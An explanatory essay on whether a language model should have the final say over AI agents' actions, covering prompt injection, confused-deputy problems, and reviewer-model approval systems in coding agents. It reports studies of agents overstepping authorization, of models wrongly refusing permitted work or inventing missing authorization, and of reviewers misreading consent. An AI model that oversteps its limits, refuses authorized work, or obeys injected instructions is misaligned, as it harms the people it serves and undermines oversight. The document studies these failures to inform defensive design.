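# Should an AI model have the final say on who is entitled to act?

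## Who decides, and what makes a decision final

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions as well as writing text. Shops use agents to answer customers, software teams use them to write and run code, and companies use them to search and update internal records. Suppose a customer tells a shop's support agent that a parcel arrived broken. The agent looks up the order and instructs the payment system to return $80 to the customer's card. Before the money moves, something has to determine whether the refund is allowed. That could be the model that proposed it, a second model that checks the first, a written rule in the surrounding software, or a person.

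Engineers disagree about whether a language model should have the final say on access. *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)*, a post from December 2025, calls it "a category error" to let a language model make access decisions. *LLMAC* (2026) instead proposes making a language model the single decision layer for access control, so that administrators no longer have to choose among several older schemes. US guidance is still at the consultation stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how authorization should work for agents. In November 2026, the project's web page at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence still listed it as soliciting comments.

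### Identity, permission and judgement

Deciding whether a refund may happen involves several questions. Authentication establishes who is making the request, such as whether this is the customer who placed the order. Authorization establishes whether that person may take a particular action on a particular thing at that time, such as whether the shop's policy lets this customer have $80 back on this order. Whether the refund is a good idea is a matter of judgement, and can remain uncertain even when the customer is known and the claim is valid, for example if the customer is reporting a fifth broken parcel this month.

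*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial that gave computer security much of its vocabulary, describes an airline where identity, permission and judgement are separate matters. A reservations clerk may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, but only the boarding staff may print a flight's full passenger list. Suppose the police ask the clerk for that list. The system has verified the clerk's identity by password, but it still refuses, because the airline deliberately withholds the list from clerks so that the right level of management reviews such requests. A manager with full authority to release the list must then decide whether to hand it over, a decision that passwords and permission tables can't settle.

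The same tutorial defines a principal as the entity that receives authorizations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. When an agent takes an action, its principal is the person, organisation or program on whose authority it acts. If the customer asks for a refund, the principal is the shop, because the agent pays the refund on the shop's authority and with the shop's money.

### How an agent acts, and how text can redirect it

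Booth and colleagues describe an agentic system as a loop that takes in instructions, fetches any further material they call for, processes the results, possibly acts, and returns a response. The system fetches and acts through tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to do something. Here, a call might name a tool "issue refund" and include an order number and the amount 80. The model only writes the request. Ordinary software around the model reads it and either carries it out or rejects it.

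The deployer also gives the model a system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any user's message. A shop's prompt might tell the agent to refund only damaged goods. That instruction influences what the model proposes, but it doesn't control the payment system. *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* treats a prompt as guidance rather than enforcement, because it describes what the deployer wants the model to do but cannot enforce limits on what the model is allowed to do.

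Prompt injection exploits the gap through text that someone plants in material a model reads, in order to redirect what the model does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as a command. The customer's email to the shop could contain a similar line about where to send the money.

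Engineers largely fixed a related weakness in databases, SQL injection, by passing user input through a separate channel that the database engine never interprets as a command. A language model has no such channel. It predicts what comes next in a single sequence of text, and nothing in that process enforces a boundary between the deployer's instructions and the stranger's email. Developers can train models to give instructions priority, or mark which passages are data, but David C expects these methods to make attacks harder without ever fully preventing them. He advises relying more on deterministic safeguards, which always give the same answer to the same input under the same rules, to limit what the system can do after an attack succeeds.

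### The security ideas behind the dispute

That advice rests on work half a century older than language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was a report to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The threat was a user with a legitimate account who wrote programs to reach other people's data. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the allowed operations in the cells.

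The panel set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it every time, and the mechanism must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases. The panel then compared a commercial system of the day, Honeywell's GCOS III, with this standard. GCOS III failed the second requirement because it suspended its memory checks whenever its supervisor program ran on a user's behalf. Treating the supervisor itself as the checking mechanism would have failed the third, because the supervisor and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

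A language model with billions of parameters is much further from meeting the size requirement. It is also hard to protect from tampering, because an attacker who cannot touch its code or weights may still change its decision by sending it an email. Anyone who wants to use a model as the monitor therefore needs another reason to trust it, such as a measured error rate, and must explain why that is an adequate substitute for a complete test. Anderson's concept also has a gap that matters for agents, because it assumes that the system has already identified every user correctly and does nothing to ensure this.

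Saltzer and Schroeder turned this line of thought into eight design principles, which they offered as warnings, not absolute rules. One of them, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. They add that designers should be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering an earlier answer, since the authority behind that answer may have changed. The warning applies to some current designs, such as *AgentBouncer* (2026), which guards coding agents by intercepting their requests to the operating system and sending some of them to a language model. It stores the model's answers for the rest of the run, and the model can extend an approval from one resource to everything under a parent resource, such as a folder. This saves many model calls, but the system then allows access to some files it has never examined.

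Least privilege is the principle that every program should run with only the powers its job needs, which limits the damage an accident or attack can do. The principle is hard to apply when nobody can list in advance what the job will need, and Booth and colleagues put that problem to the public as an open question. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A company asks an agent to summarise the issues in one engineering project, but the agent's credential lets it read many projects. The server accepts a request for any of them, even though the assignment covers only one, and nothing in the credential records that limit.

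The closest parallel to the refund agent's problem is a billing accident described in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler, a program that translates source code, ran at the timesharing company Tymshare. It had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the company also kept its billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no right to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed the billing data. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and itself, and could not indicate to the operating system which one a given write relied on. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a file and carries the right to use it. The compiler would write its statistics with its own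 token and the debugging output with one that the user supplied.

An agent that reads a stranger's email while holding the shop's payment key is in the compiler's position, and common agent software does not change that by default. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of two widely used agent frameworks, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools a model can call, but none of them, by default, checks the values in a call against a policy before running it. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a scripted model output that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain made the change. Because the output was scripted, the demonstration shows how the software handles a bad call, but not how often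 a model would write one. Developers can add the missing check themselves. If they don't, the only evidence that anyone authorized an action is that the model requested it.

Hardy's remedy, a separate token for each purpose, only partly works for language models. It was enough for the compiler because the code had two distinct purposes and lacked only a way to express them. A language model receives the shop's instructions and the stranger's text in one stream, and it may mix up the purposes before it picks a token. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and says designers can reduce the risk but not remove it.

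In network engineering, IETF's *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (1997), a draft from the body that writes internet standards, separates a policy decision point, which works out the answer, from a policy enforcement point, which carries it out. Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin (2000) describe the exchange in the published version. When a router receives a request to reserve bandwidth, its enforcement point sends the details to the decision point, then admits or rejects the request according to the reply. For agents, enforcement outside the model does not make the decision independent of the model, because an enforcement point will carry out the answer it receives whether it comes from a language model or a written rule.

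### What "final arbiter" means

The final arbiter of an action is the component whose approval is enough for the action to take effect, with no later check able to refuse it. If several components must all agree, none of them is the final arbiter. A later check is one that happens after the approval but before the action takes effect. An auditor who spots a bad refund the next morning is not a later check in this sense, because the money has already been sent, even if the auditor may get it back.

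A model is clearly an adviser if a later check can override its approval. Yavatkar and colleagues allow a router to consult a local decision point first. The answer then goes to the main decision point, which may override it and which they call the "final authority". A model in the local position would therefore be an adviser, however often the main decision point agreed with it. *LLMAC* presents the model as the decision layer but also lists validating its decisions before enforcement among the safeguards. If the validator can refuse a decision, the model does not have the final say.

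The router design also contains a precedent for a model that can only veto. Processing may stop at a local "no", while a local "yes" still has to go to the main decision point. When a model can only veto, an action takes effect only if the written rules permit it and the model approves it. A mistaken approval by the model can't let through an action that the rules don't permit, so the model is not the final arbiter even if it runs last. If the model instead fills gaps in the rules, actions that the rules permit take effect without its approval, and its approval is enough for actions that the rules neither permit nor forbid. The same model can therefore be final for some actions in a system and not for others.

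The comparison is only as good as the rules in *R*. A payment key that permits "refunds", with no limit on amount or recipient, technically authorizes every refund the agent makes, but the model has the final say on how much to pay and to whom.

A related problem arises when a rule depends on a fact that the model supplied. Suppose the policy engine, the software that applies the shop's written rules, releases a refund whenever a field reads "damaged", and the model fills in that field. The policy engine makes the final decision on the payment, but only the model has judged whether the goods were damaged. Other sources of facts create the same risk. *Agenra* (2026), a rule-based design, acknowledges that a compromised directory can return a wrong address even when the design's monitor follows the lookup rule correctly.

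Under this definition, a person who approves every request is fully a final arbiter, because they could refuse and nothing happens without their approval. This is true even if they never refuse. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, warns that agents that ask too often train people to click "allow" by reflex.

### Four arrangements

Designs for agents differ in where they put that power.

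- The acting model decides. The model that carries out the task also judges whether it may take each step. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) does this deliberately, by building the permission check into the model's own reasoning. A developer who leaves the frameworks in Mellafe Zuvic's audit at their default settings gets much the same arrangement without choosing it.
- A reviewer model decides. A separate model call approves or blocks what the acting model proposes, and its approval releases the action.
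- Fixed rules decide. Mellafe Zuvic's own remedy, ScopeGate, compares each proposed call with lists and limits that an operator wrote beforehand, and no language model takes part. *Agentao* (2026) runs its refusal rules first and can return "allow", "deny" or "prompt", the last of which puts the question to someone outside the rules.
- Rules and a model decide together. This covers the veto-only design as well as designs in which a model handles whatever the rules leave open.

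In the mixed arrangement, who has the final say depends mostly on what happens to an action that no rule covers. *AgentBouncer* applies a fixed profile first, and its model makes the final decision on anything the profile doesn't cover. *Trident* (2026) also combines models with a rule-based monitor, but it sends a call that no rule covers to the user, provided the call first passes a root policy. Its designers decided against asking the policy-writing model for a new rule at that point, reasoning that the model planning the task would then control the policy meant to restrain it.

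## When the acting model judges its own authority

The simplest design needs only a prompt and a credential. For example, a shop writes its refund policy into the system prompt, gives the model a payment key that works for any order, and leaves it to apply the policy to each customer. Nothing else checks refunds against the policy, so the acting model has the final say on every payment the key can make.

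*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traced the code of OpenClaw and three related open-source systems that connect a model to chat channels and tools. These systems check little beyond which messages reach the agent and whether it can use a few tools reserved for the owner. None gives the model a list of what the sender may do, and the researchers found no check that compares a tool call with the sender's permissions. This is deliberate in OpenClaw, whose security policy assumes a personal assistant with one trusted operator. That assumption is reasonable on someone's own laptop but not at a support desk that anyone can write to.

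### How a model learns whose instructions count

A model in this position has to rank the sources of its instructions, and developers train it to do so. OpenAI publishes its intended ranking in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every instruction has an authority level, and that when two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. OpenAI's own hard rules come first, and neither developers nor users can override them. The developer's instructions come next, then the user's. Commands inside other material, such as a web page or a forwarded email, have no authority by default. The shop's agent should therefore put the refund policy above a customer's plea and ignore an order hidden in the customer's attachment.

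The current version of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values and calls for good judgement in situations that the instructions don't address. The ranking remains, with OpenAI setting the boundaries, developers directing their applications within them, and users directing the model's work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice.

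Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), relies more on judgement. The company hopes that its model, Claude, will usually understand its situation well enough to work out any sensible rule for itself, and will act well in cases that written rules don't cover. Anthropic counts itself, the operators who build on its models, and end users as Claude's "principals". That is a broader sense than the one used here, in which only the shop is the principal for a refund.

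Training makes a model likely to follow such a ranking, but it doesn't block the model's mistakes. A model that misranks two instructions writes the wrong tool call, and in this design the call goes through. OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, relays a similar statement from OpenAI about the October version. Training can lag behind the document or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation in use. A model may also give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong answers elsewhere. OpenAI describes the Spec as one layer of a product that includes monitoring and policy enforcement, so a developer who relies on the ranking alone depends on it more than OpenAI does.

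### What the design offers

The main attraction is that there is little to build. Nobody has to translate the refund policy into fields and conditions, or connect the agent to a permissions database. A manager can read the rules and change them by editing a paragraph.

The model can also handle cases that the policy's author never considered. Suppose a refund policy covers damaged goods, and a customer receives an undamaged kettle with a foreign plug. Applied literally, the policy doesn't allow a refund. A model can work out that the shop would probably want to pay, or can at least ask a member of staff. But it has the same freedom when the shop meant to exclude something, and it has to use the policy's wording to distinguish deliberate exclusions from oversights.

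Leaving out enforcement also lets agents solve more tasks at lower cost. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then with the operating system limiting their privileges, network access and file writes. The agents used models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Under the strictest settings, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost per task rose, by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but by far the largest rise in cost, while Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success and its cost rose by only 21%.

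Some of that loss may have been unavoidable, because seven of the 89 tasks had no solution that complied with the restrictions. The agents also learned of the limits only when commands failed, so describing the limits in the prompt might have reduced the loss. The experiment measured the effect of enforcing limits and did not test whether the same agents would have respected limits that existed only in a prompt.

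### How well models keep to stated permissions

The tau-bench family of benchmarks closely resembles the refund agent's situation. Davidovich and colleagues note that tau-bench states a business's rules in the prompt and enforces only basic validity checks. A success score on such a test reflects both finishing the task and obeying the rules, so the score alone doesn't show what share of actions were forbidden. Several studies from 2026 measured more directly whether models stay within their permissions. Their results differ enormously, mostly because some models received an explicit rule and a clean record, while others had to infer a boundary in the middle of a job.

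Models do best when the rule is explicit. In *Consent as Continuing Governance*, Ren (2026) gave five chat systems, including ones running GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5, a picture of the researcher and a licence record. The stated rule allowed use of a person's likeness only with that person's valid permission for the purpose. The systems never allowed the use in the 540 runs where the record showed no valid permission, for instance because the subject had refused or withdrawn it. When Ren left out the rule and asked for advertising material, they produced it in 12 of 75 runs without valid permission.

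Even with the rule in place, an irrelevant fact could change the answer. In one set of 15 runs, no licence existed and a note described the picture as AI-generated. The systems allowed the use in 5 of them, reasoning that the picture showed no real person, although it was a recognisable likeness of Ren. The pilot involved one person's face and no tools, so it tests whether a model can read a permission more than whether it follows one while working.

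In *Can Is Not May*, Celebi (2026) gave models mock tools and counted proposing an unauthorized call as a violation. The benchmark, AuthorityBench, has 54 scenarios. The prompt lists the tools the agent may use, and some scenarios also limit how it may use them, for example by confining file reads to one folder. Celebi compared prompt-only rules with several kinds of outside check across four models, and completed 7,427 of 10,800 planned trials before a usage quota ran out.

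Under prompt-only rules, the models attempted unauthorized actions in 18.3% of trials with what Celebi calls ambient pressure. In these trials, the text made the violation seem normal, for instance with a remark that the user had approved reading system files, which the model could not check. The rate was 1.2% for straightforward requests, which is the better estimate for an agent that nobody is pressuring. It was 1.7% for overt attacks, because the models tended to recognise and refuse them.

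The 18.3% average also combines very different models. GPT-5.4 violated its permissions in 1.0% of the pressured trials, GLM-5 in 15.8%, Kimi-K2.5 in 30.8% and MiniMax-M2.5 in 40.0%. Celebi repeated each scenario up to ten times per model, and the repeats nearly always gave the same result, so the roughly 655 pressured trials are closer to 67 independent observations, which makes these figures less precise. Celebi also built Veto, a rule-based product that does the job prompts do in this design, which is a reason for someone else to replicate the study.

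In real work, a user's instruction often implies limits that the user doesn't state. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions and developed them into 286 tasks. In one, a user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. The agent finds the fix, but it also posts sensitive code to the forum from the user's account. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 in three harnesses (software that runs a model in a loop and carries out its tool calls). The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort.

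Zhang and colleagues seem to overstate the risk when they infer that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what the user authorized. They started from cases in which an agent had already overstepped, and each task contains some pressure to overstep, so ordinary work should produce a lower rate. The comparisons within the study are more useful. On matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under everyday pressures (23.5%) than in response to planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Extra reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The researchers adjusted for model, harness and domain, but they didn't control which agents consulted the user, so consulting may not have caused the lower rate.

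A model can also get authorization wrong by refusing work it has permission to do. Siu and colleagues counted both errors with 135 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but they differ in one fact that decides whether the model should act or refuse, such as whether the user's permissions cover the file. A model passes a pair only if it gets both scenarios right, so one that always refuses scores zero. Ten models, tested in April and May 2026, passed 5.8% of pairs when their input left out the deciding fact. This result is a poor measure of their judgement, since the two scenarios looked identical to them, but OpenClaw and similar systems put a model in the same position.

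When the models were given the user's permissions and the source of each document, they passed 49%. They refused 86% of unauthorized requests, up from 40%, but still failed to complete about 37% of authorized ones. The researchers examined 500 failures on authorized requests from across the experiment. In 22% of these, the model refused because the material seemed sensitive, as with HR data, and didn't mention anyone's permissions. In another 12%, it claimed that some authorization was missing when nothing in its input indicated this. The test's five-turn limit caused about 15% of the failures with full information.

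GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98% of unauthorized requests in this test but completed only 33% to 61% of authorized ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorized requests but refused only 32% of unauthorized ones. Celebi did not measure whether agents finished their tasks in AuthorityBench, so GPT-5.4's good result there, 1.0%, could partly reflect the same excessive caution.

### The model as judge in its own case

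Critics of the design think its problem is structural and that a better score wouldn't fix it. *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* argues that language models have no intrinsic understanding of obligation, revocation or consequence. Celebi compares a model deciding that it has permission to one deciding that its own plan is correct, and argues that neither decision guarantees anything. The developer has trained the model to finish tasks, and this design also has it decide whether it may take the next step.

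There is only weak evidence that pressure to complete a task distorts a model's judgement of its own authority. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between task completion and overstepping across the 24 combinations they tested. GLM 5.3 completed about 95% of its tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol about as many, but GLM 5.3 had the highest overstepping rate of any combination and GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest. Once the models tested by Siu and colleagues had the relevant facts, they were more likely to carry out neither half of a pair than both.

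The objection is stronger when it is based on the lack of an independent check. If a model wrongly accepts a remark that "the user said it's okay", the same mistake leads it both to make the tool call and to approve it, and nothing else in the system can catch the error. This would be true even of a model with no bias towards finishing.

There is some evidence that better training will make such mistakes rare enough to ignore. OpenAI tests its models against the whole Model Spec and reports broad improvement over time, only a small part of which comes from judging older models by newer policies. Ren's systems made no errors in the 540 runs with an explicit rule. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than GPT-5.4, still overstepped in at least 10.5% of runs in every combination that Zhang and colleagues tried. None of these studies tested successive models from one developer on the same permission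 tasks without enforcement, so they can't establish a trend. Nor did any include GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

The acceptable error rate depends on the volume of requests and how much harm a mistake does. Ren's 540 runs produced no errors, but even if the runs had been independent, that result would be compatible with a true error rate of about one in 180. They weren't independent, because Ren repeated the same few cases. At that rate, a shop that receives 1,000 invalid refund claims a day would pay five or six of them. It might accept that for $80 refunds, but probably not for changes to the account that receives its revenue.

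Training also can't give a model information that the software leaves out. In the systems that Siu and colleagues audited, a finance director and an intern can send the same request for the payroll file, and the model has no reliable information about which of them is asking or what that person may see. It therefore can't give the right answer to both, however good its judgement.

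## A second model that approves actions in coding agents

When an acting model wrongly concludes that it has permission, only something separate from it can stop the action. In coding agents, the developer used to do this. Anthropic's Claude Code asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, and OpenAI's Codex asked before it did anything outside a restricted area. These prompts interrupted long tasks, and many users found ways to avoid them. In 2026 both companies assigned the approvals to a reviewer model, which lets most of these actions go ahead without a person watching.

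Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, lists some of the accidents that led to the change. Agents at the company had deleted branches (separate lines of work on a codebase) from a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. Anthropic calls such actions overeager, meaning that the model, in trying to help, goes beyond what the user authorized.

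### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode, Anthropic's version of the design, checks each action in a fixed order and stops at the first step that applies. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, written rules come first. A user or administrator can list commands that Claude Code must always allow, refuse or ask about, and ordinary software applies the list. The software then allows actions that only read, such as searching files, and edits to files in the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo those edits. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer model, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project.

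Auto mode also suspends the user's broadest allow-rules. A rule that permits any Python script, for example, permits almost any action. If such rules stayed in force, the reviewer would never examine the commands that could do the most damage.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reviews the same material again and reasons in writing before making a final decision. In Anthropic's March tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of legitimate actions, and adding the second cut that to 0.4%. But the second stage also allowed some actions that the first had rightly blocked, raising the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

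The reviewer receives the user's messages and the acting model's tool calls. Claude Code removes the acting model's prose so that it can't sway the reviewer, for instance with a claim that the user implicitly approved the action earlier. It also removes tool results, because hostile text usually enters through them. When Anthropic tried including the prose and results, the reviewer became worse at judging overeager actions, possibly because a longer transcript leaves more room for the acting model's framing. With tool calls alone, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

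The omission makes some actions hard to judge. If the agent cancels a job called "abc123" that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

The reviewer's instructions contain "hard deny" rules, which neither a user's request nor a listed exception is meant to override. By default, these cover sending private data to outsiders. Softer rules cover destructive steps such as a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project. A user can clear a soft rule by asking for the exact action, as in "force-push this branch", but a general request such as "clean up the repo" is not enough. All these rules are prose for the model to interpret, so even a hard deny rule works only if the model recognises that it covers the action. For actions that must never run, Anthropic's configuration guide points administrators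 to the written deny-rules instead, which software applies before the reviewer model runs.

The reviewer is therefore the final arbiter for most shell commands that no written rule covers.

When the second model blocks an action, the acting model receives a reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is available, as in an automated overnight run, the agent skips the blocked action and carries on, whereas the March version ended the run. A review that produces no usable answer counts as a refusal.

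### Auto-review at the edge of the sandbox

Codex runs its agent in a sandbox, where the operating system limits the files and networks the agent can reach. The agent works inside the sandbox without review, but it must ask for anything outside, such as a network connection or a file in another folder. Under Auto-review, a second Codex agent answers these requests instead of the user. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, says this changes the reviewer but doesn't grant permission, because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

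Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* why OpenAI separated approving actions from taking them. They share the worry that a model trained to finish tasks will treat an approval step as one more obstacle, though the evidence for this is thin. They also say that a separate model call with one narrow job is easier to test, monitor and improve, a reason that doesn't depend on the worry being correct.

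OpenAI gives its reviewer different evidence than Anthropic does. The reviewer reads the user's messages, the acting model's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and their results. It can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. OpenAI withholds only the acting model's private reasoning. Its reviewer therefore has more facts to work with than Anthropic's, but it also reads more text written by the acting model or a stranger.

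Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 (93%) stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The user therefore got three prompts instead of 720. Most of the reduction in review comes from the sandbox.

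After a denial, Codex instructs the acting model not to seek the same result another way. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the current turn. The user can approve one retry of the exact action that was denied, but the retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if its policy doesn't allow users to override that type of denial. While Auto-review is on, the reviewer treats the user's approval as evidence and keeps the final say.

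### What the reviewers miss

Anthropic measured the full two-stage review on three sets of actions in March 2026. Its false-positive rate, the share of legitimate actions it blocked, was 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by employees. Its false-negative rate, the share of actions it should have blocked but allowed, was 17% on 52 real overeager actions (about nine of them) and 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. The 17% is only a rough estimate because the set of 52 is so small. Each case required a real agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session.

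Trębacz and colleagues report that the Auto-review reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager cases, but they don't state how many cases there were. It approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. The reviewer at the time ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort. Its 9.7% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% can't be used to rank the products, because OpenAI generated its cases and Anthropic collected them from live sessions.

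In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its reviewer correctly identified the force-push or deletion as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. One user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes to a codebase), and the reviewer treated this as permission for a force-push. It could also mistake approval of an earlier, similar action for consent. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

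The distinction between permission and judgement in the airline example applies here too, and the model does better at judgement, the part usually thought to need discretion. Language models have plenty of the technical knowledge needed to recognise that a command could destroy data. But whether the user agreed to a particular deletion depends on what that person said and meant. A longer list of dangerous commands wouldn't help, because a force-push is proper when the user has asked for one.

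Given the 17%, Anthropic itself considers the reviewer a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all the prompts, but arguably a step backwards for people who read every prompt carefully. Much of the case for auto mode therefore depends on how carefully people read the prompts.

### Against the people it replaced

Users apparently don't review permission prompts very carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts. That figure alone proves little, since most commands are harmless and Auto-review approved an even larger share of what it examined. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before starting work, which is stronger evidence. They evidently push back when they have something substantial to read, although a plan also offers more to disagree with than a single command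 does.

Approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "approve" without reading, also leads people to remove the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule to let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic puts rules that allow every shell command at 5% and rules that allow any script in a language such as Python or JavaScript at another 43%. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had likewise allowed every command beginning with "python". Without a reviewer model, then, many developers' agents would run commands with very little review.

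Anthropic then directly compared the reviewer with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Once per session, the organisers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run, and recorded the response. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

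A second check adds little if the person doing it has stopped reading the commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. That leaves 110 that got past both. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode stopped alone.

This result may not fully carry over to real work, because the testers had no code of their own at stake. An engineer about to wipe a live database may check more carefully than someone paid to complete a study, so 13.6% is a poor estimate for careful engineers working on systems they are responsible for. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is better evidence of fatigue, because the setting was equally artificial throughout, though the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones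 who clicked fastest.

The 89% is also hard to generalise from, because the commands in the study were clearly dangerous and the reviewer is good at recognising danger. Most of its real misses were commands that were wrong only because the user never agreed to them, and the study provides much less evidence about those. Anthropic also doesn't give a false-positive rate for the study, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-positive rate measured in March makes it unlikely that indiscriminate blocking explains the result.

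Results from real sessions are consistent with the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to such use. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

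Unlike the experiment, that comparison involved real stakes, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different work or habits. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions more readily for minor matters, the share with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode were no safer. The result supports the claim that auto mode is no worse than manual approval, but it is weaker evidence for the size of the difference.

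Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a customer article published by Anthropic, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. It may be, but false positives alone could produce that figure. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one denial.

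The engineers she interviewed don't rely on the reviewer for everything. One at Gusto leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use fixed rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder with all its contents. Anthropic also recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Human review is consistent with the tester study if the person reads a few important prompts rather than many routine ones.

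### When nobody has stated the limits

The worst result for auto mode comes from outside the company. In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 routine maintenance requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a shared cluster, restart services and clear out stored files. They deliberately made many of the requests ambiguous and placed forbidden targets beside permitted ones, such as two jobs with the same ticket number but different owners. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of the 142 that went beyond the permitted targets, auto mode allowed 115, or 81.0%.

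The 17% and 81% rates describe the same product within weeks of each other, but they come from different kinds of cases. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so a person had already found each one objectionable. Ji and colleagues counted any action on a wrong target, in situations they had built to make wrong targets easy to hit. They say the two rates aren't comparable. Auto mode also exempts some types of action from review by design, which contributes to the gap. Among the actions that did reach the reviewer, it missed 64 of the 91 on wrong targets (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 legitimate ones.

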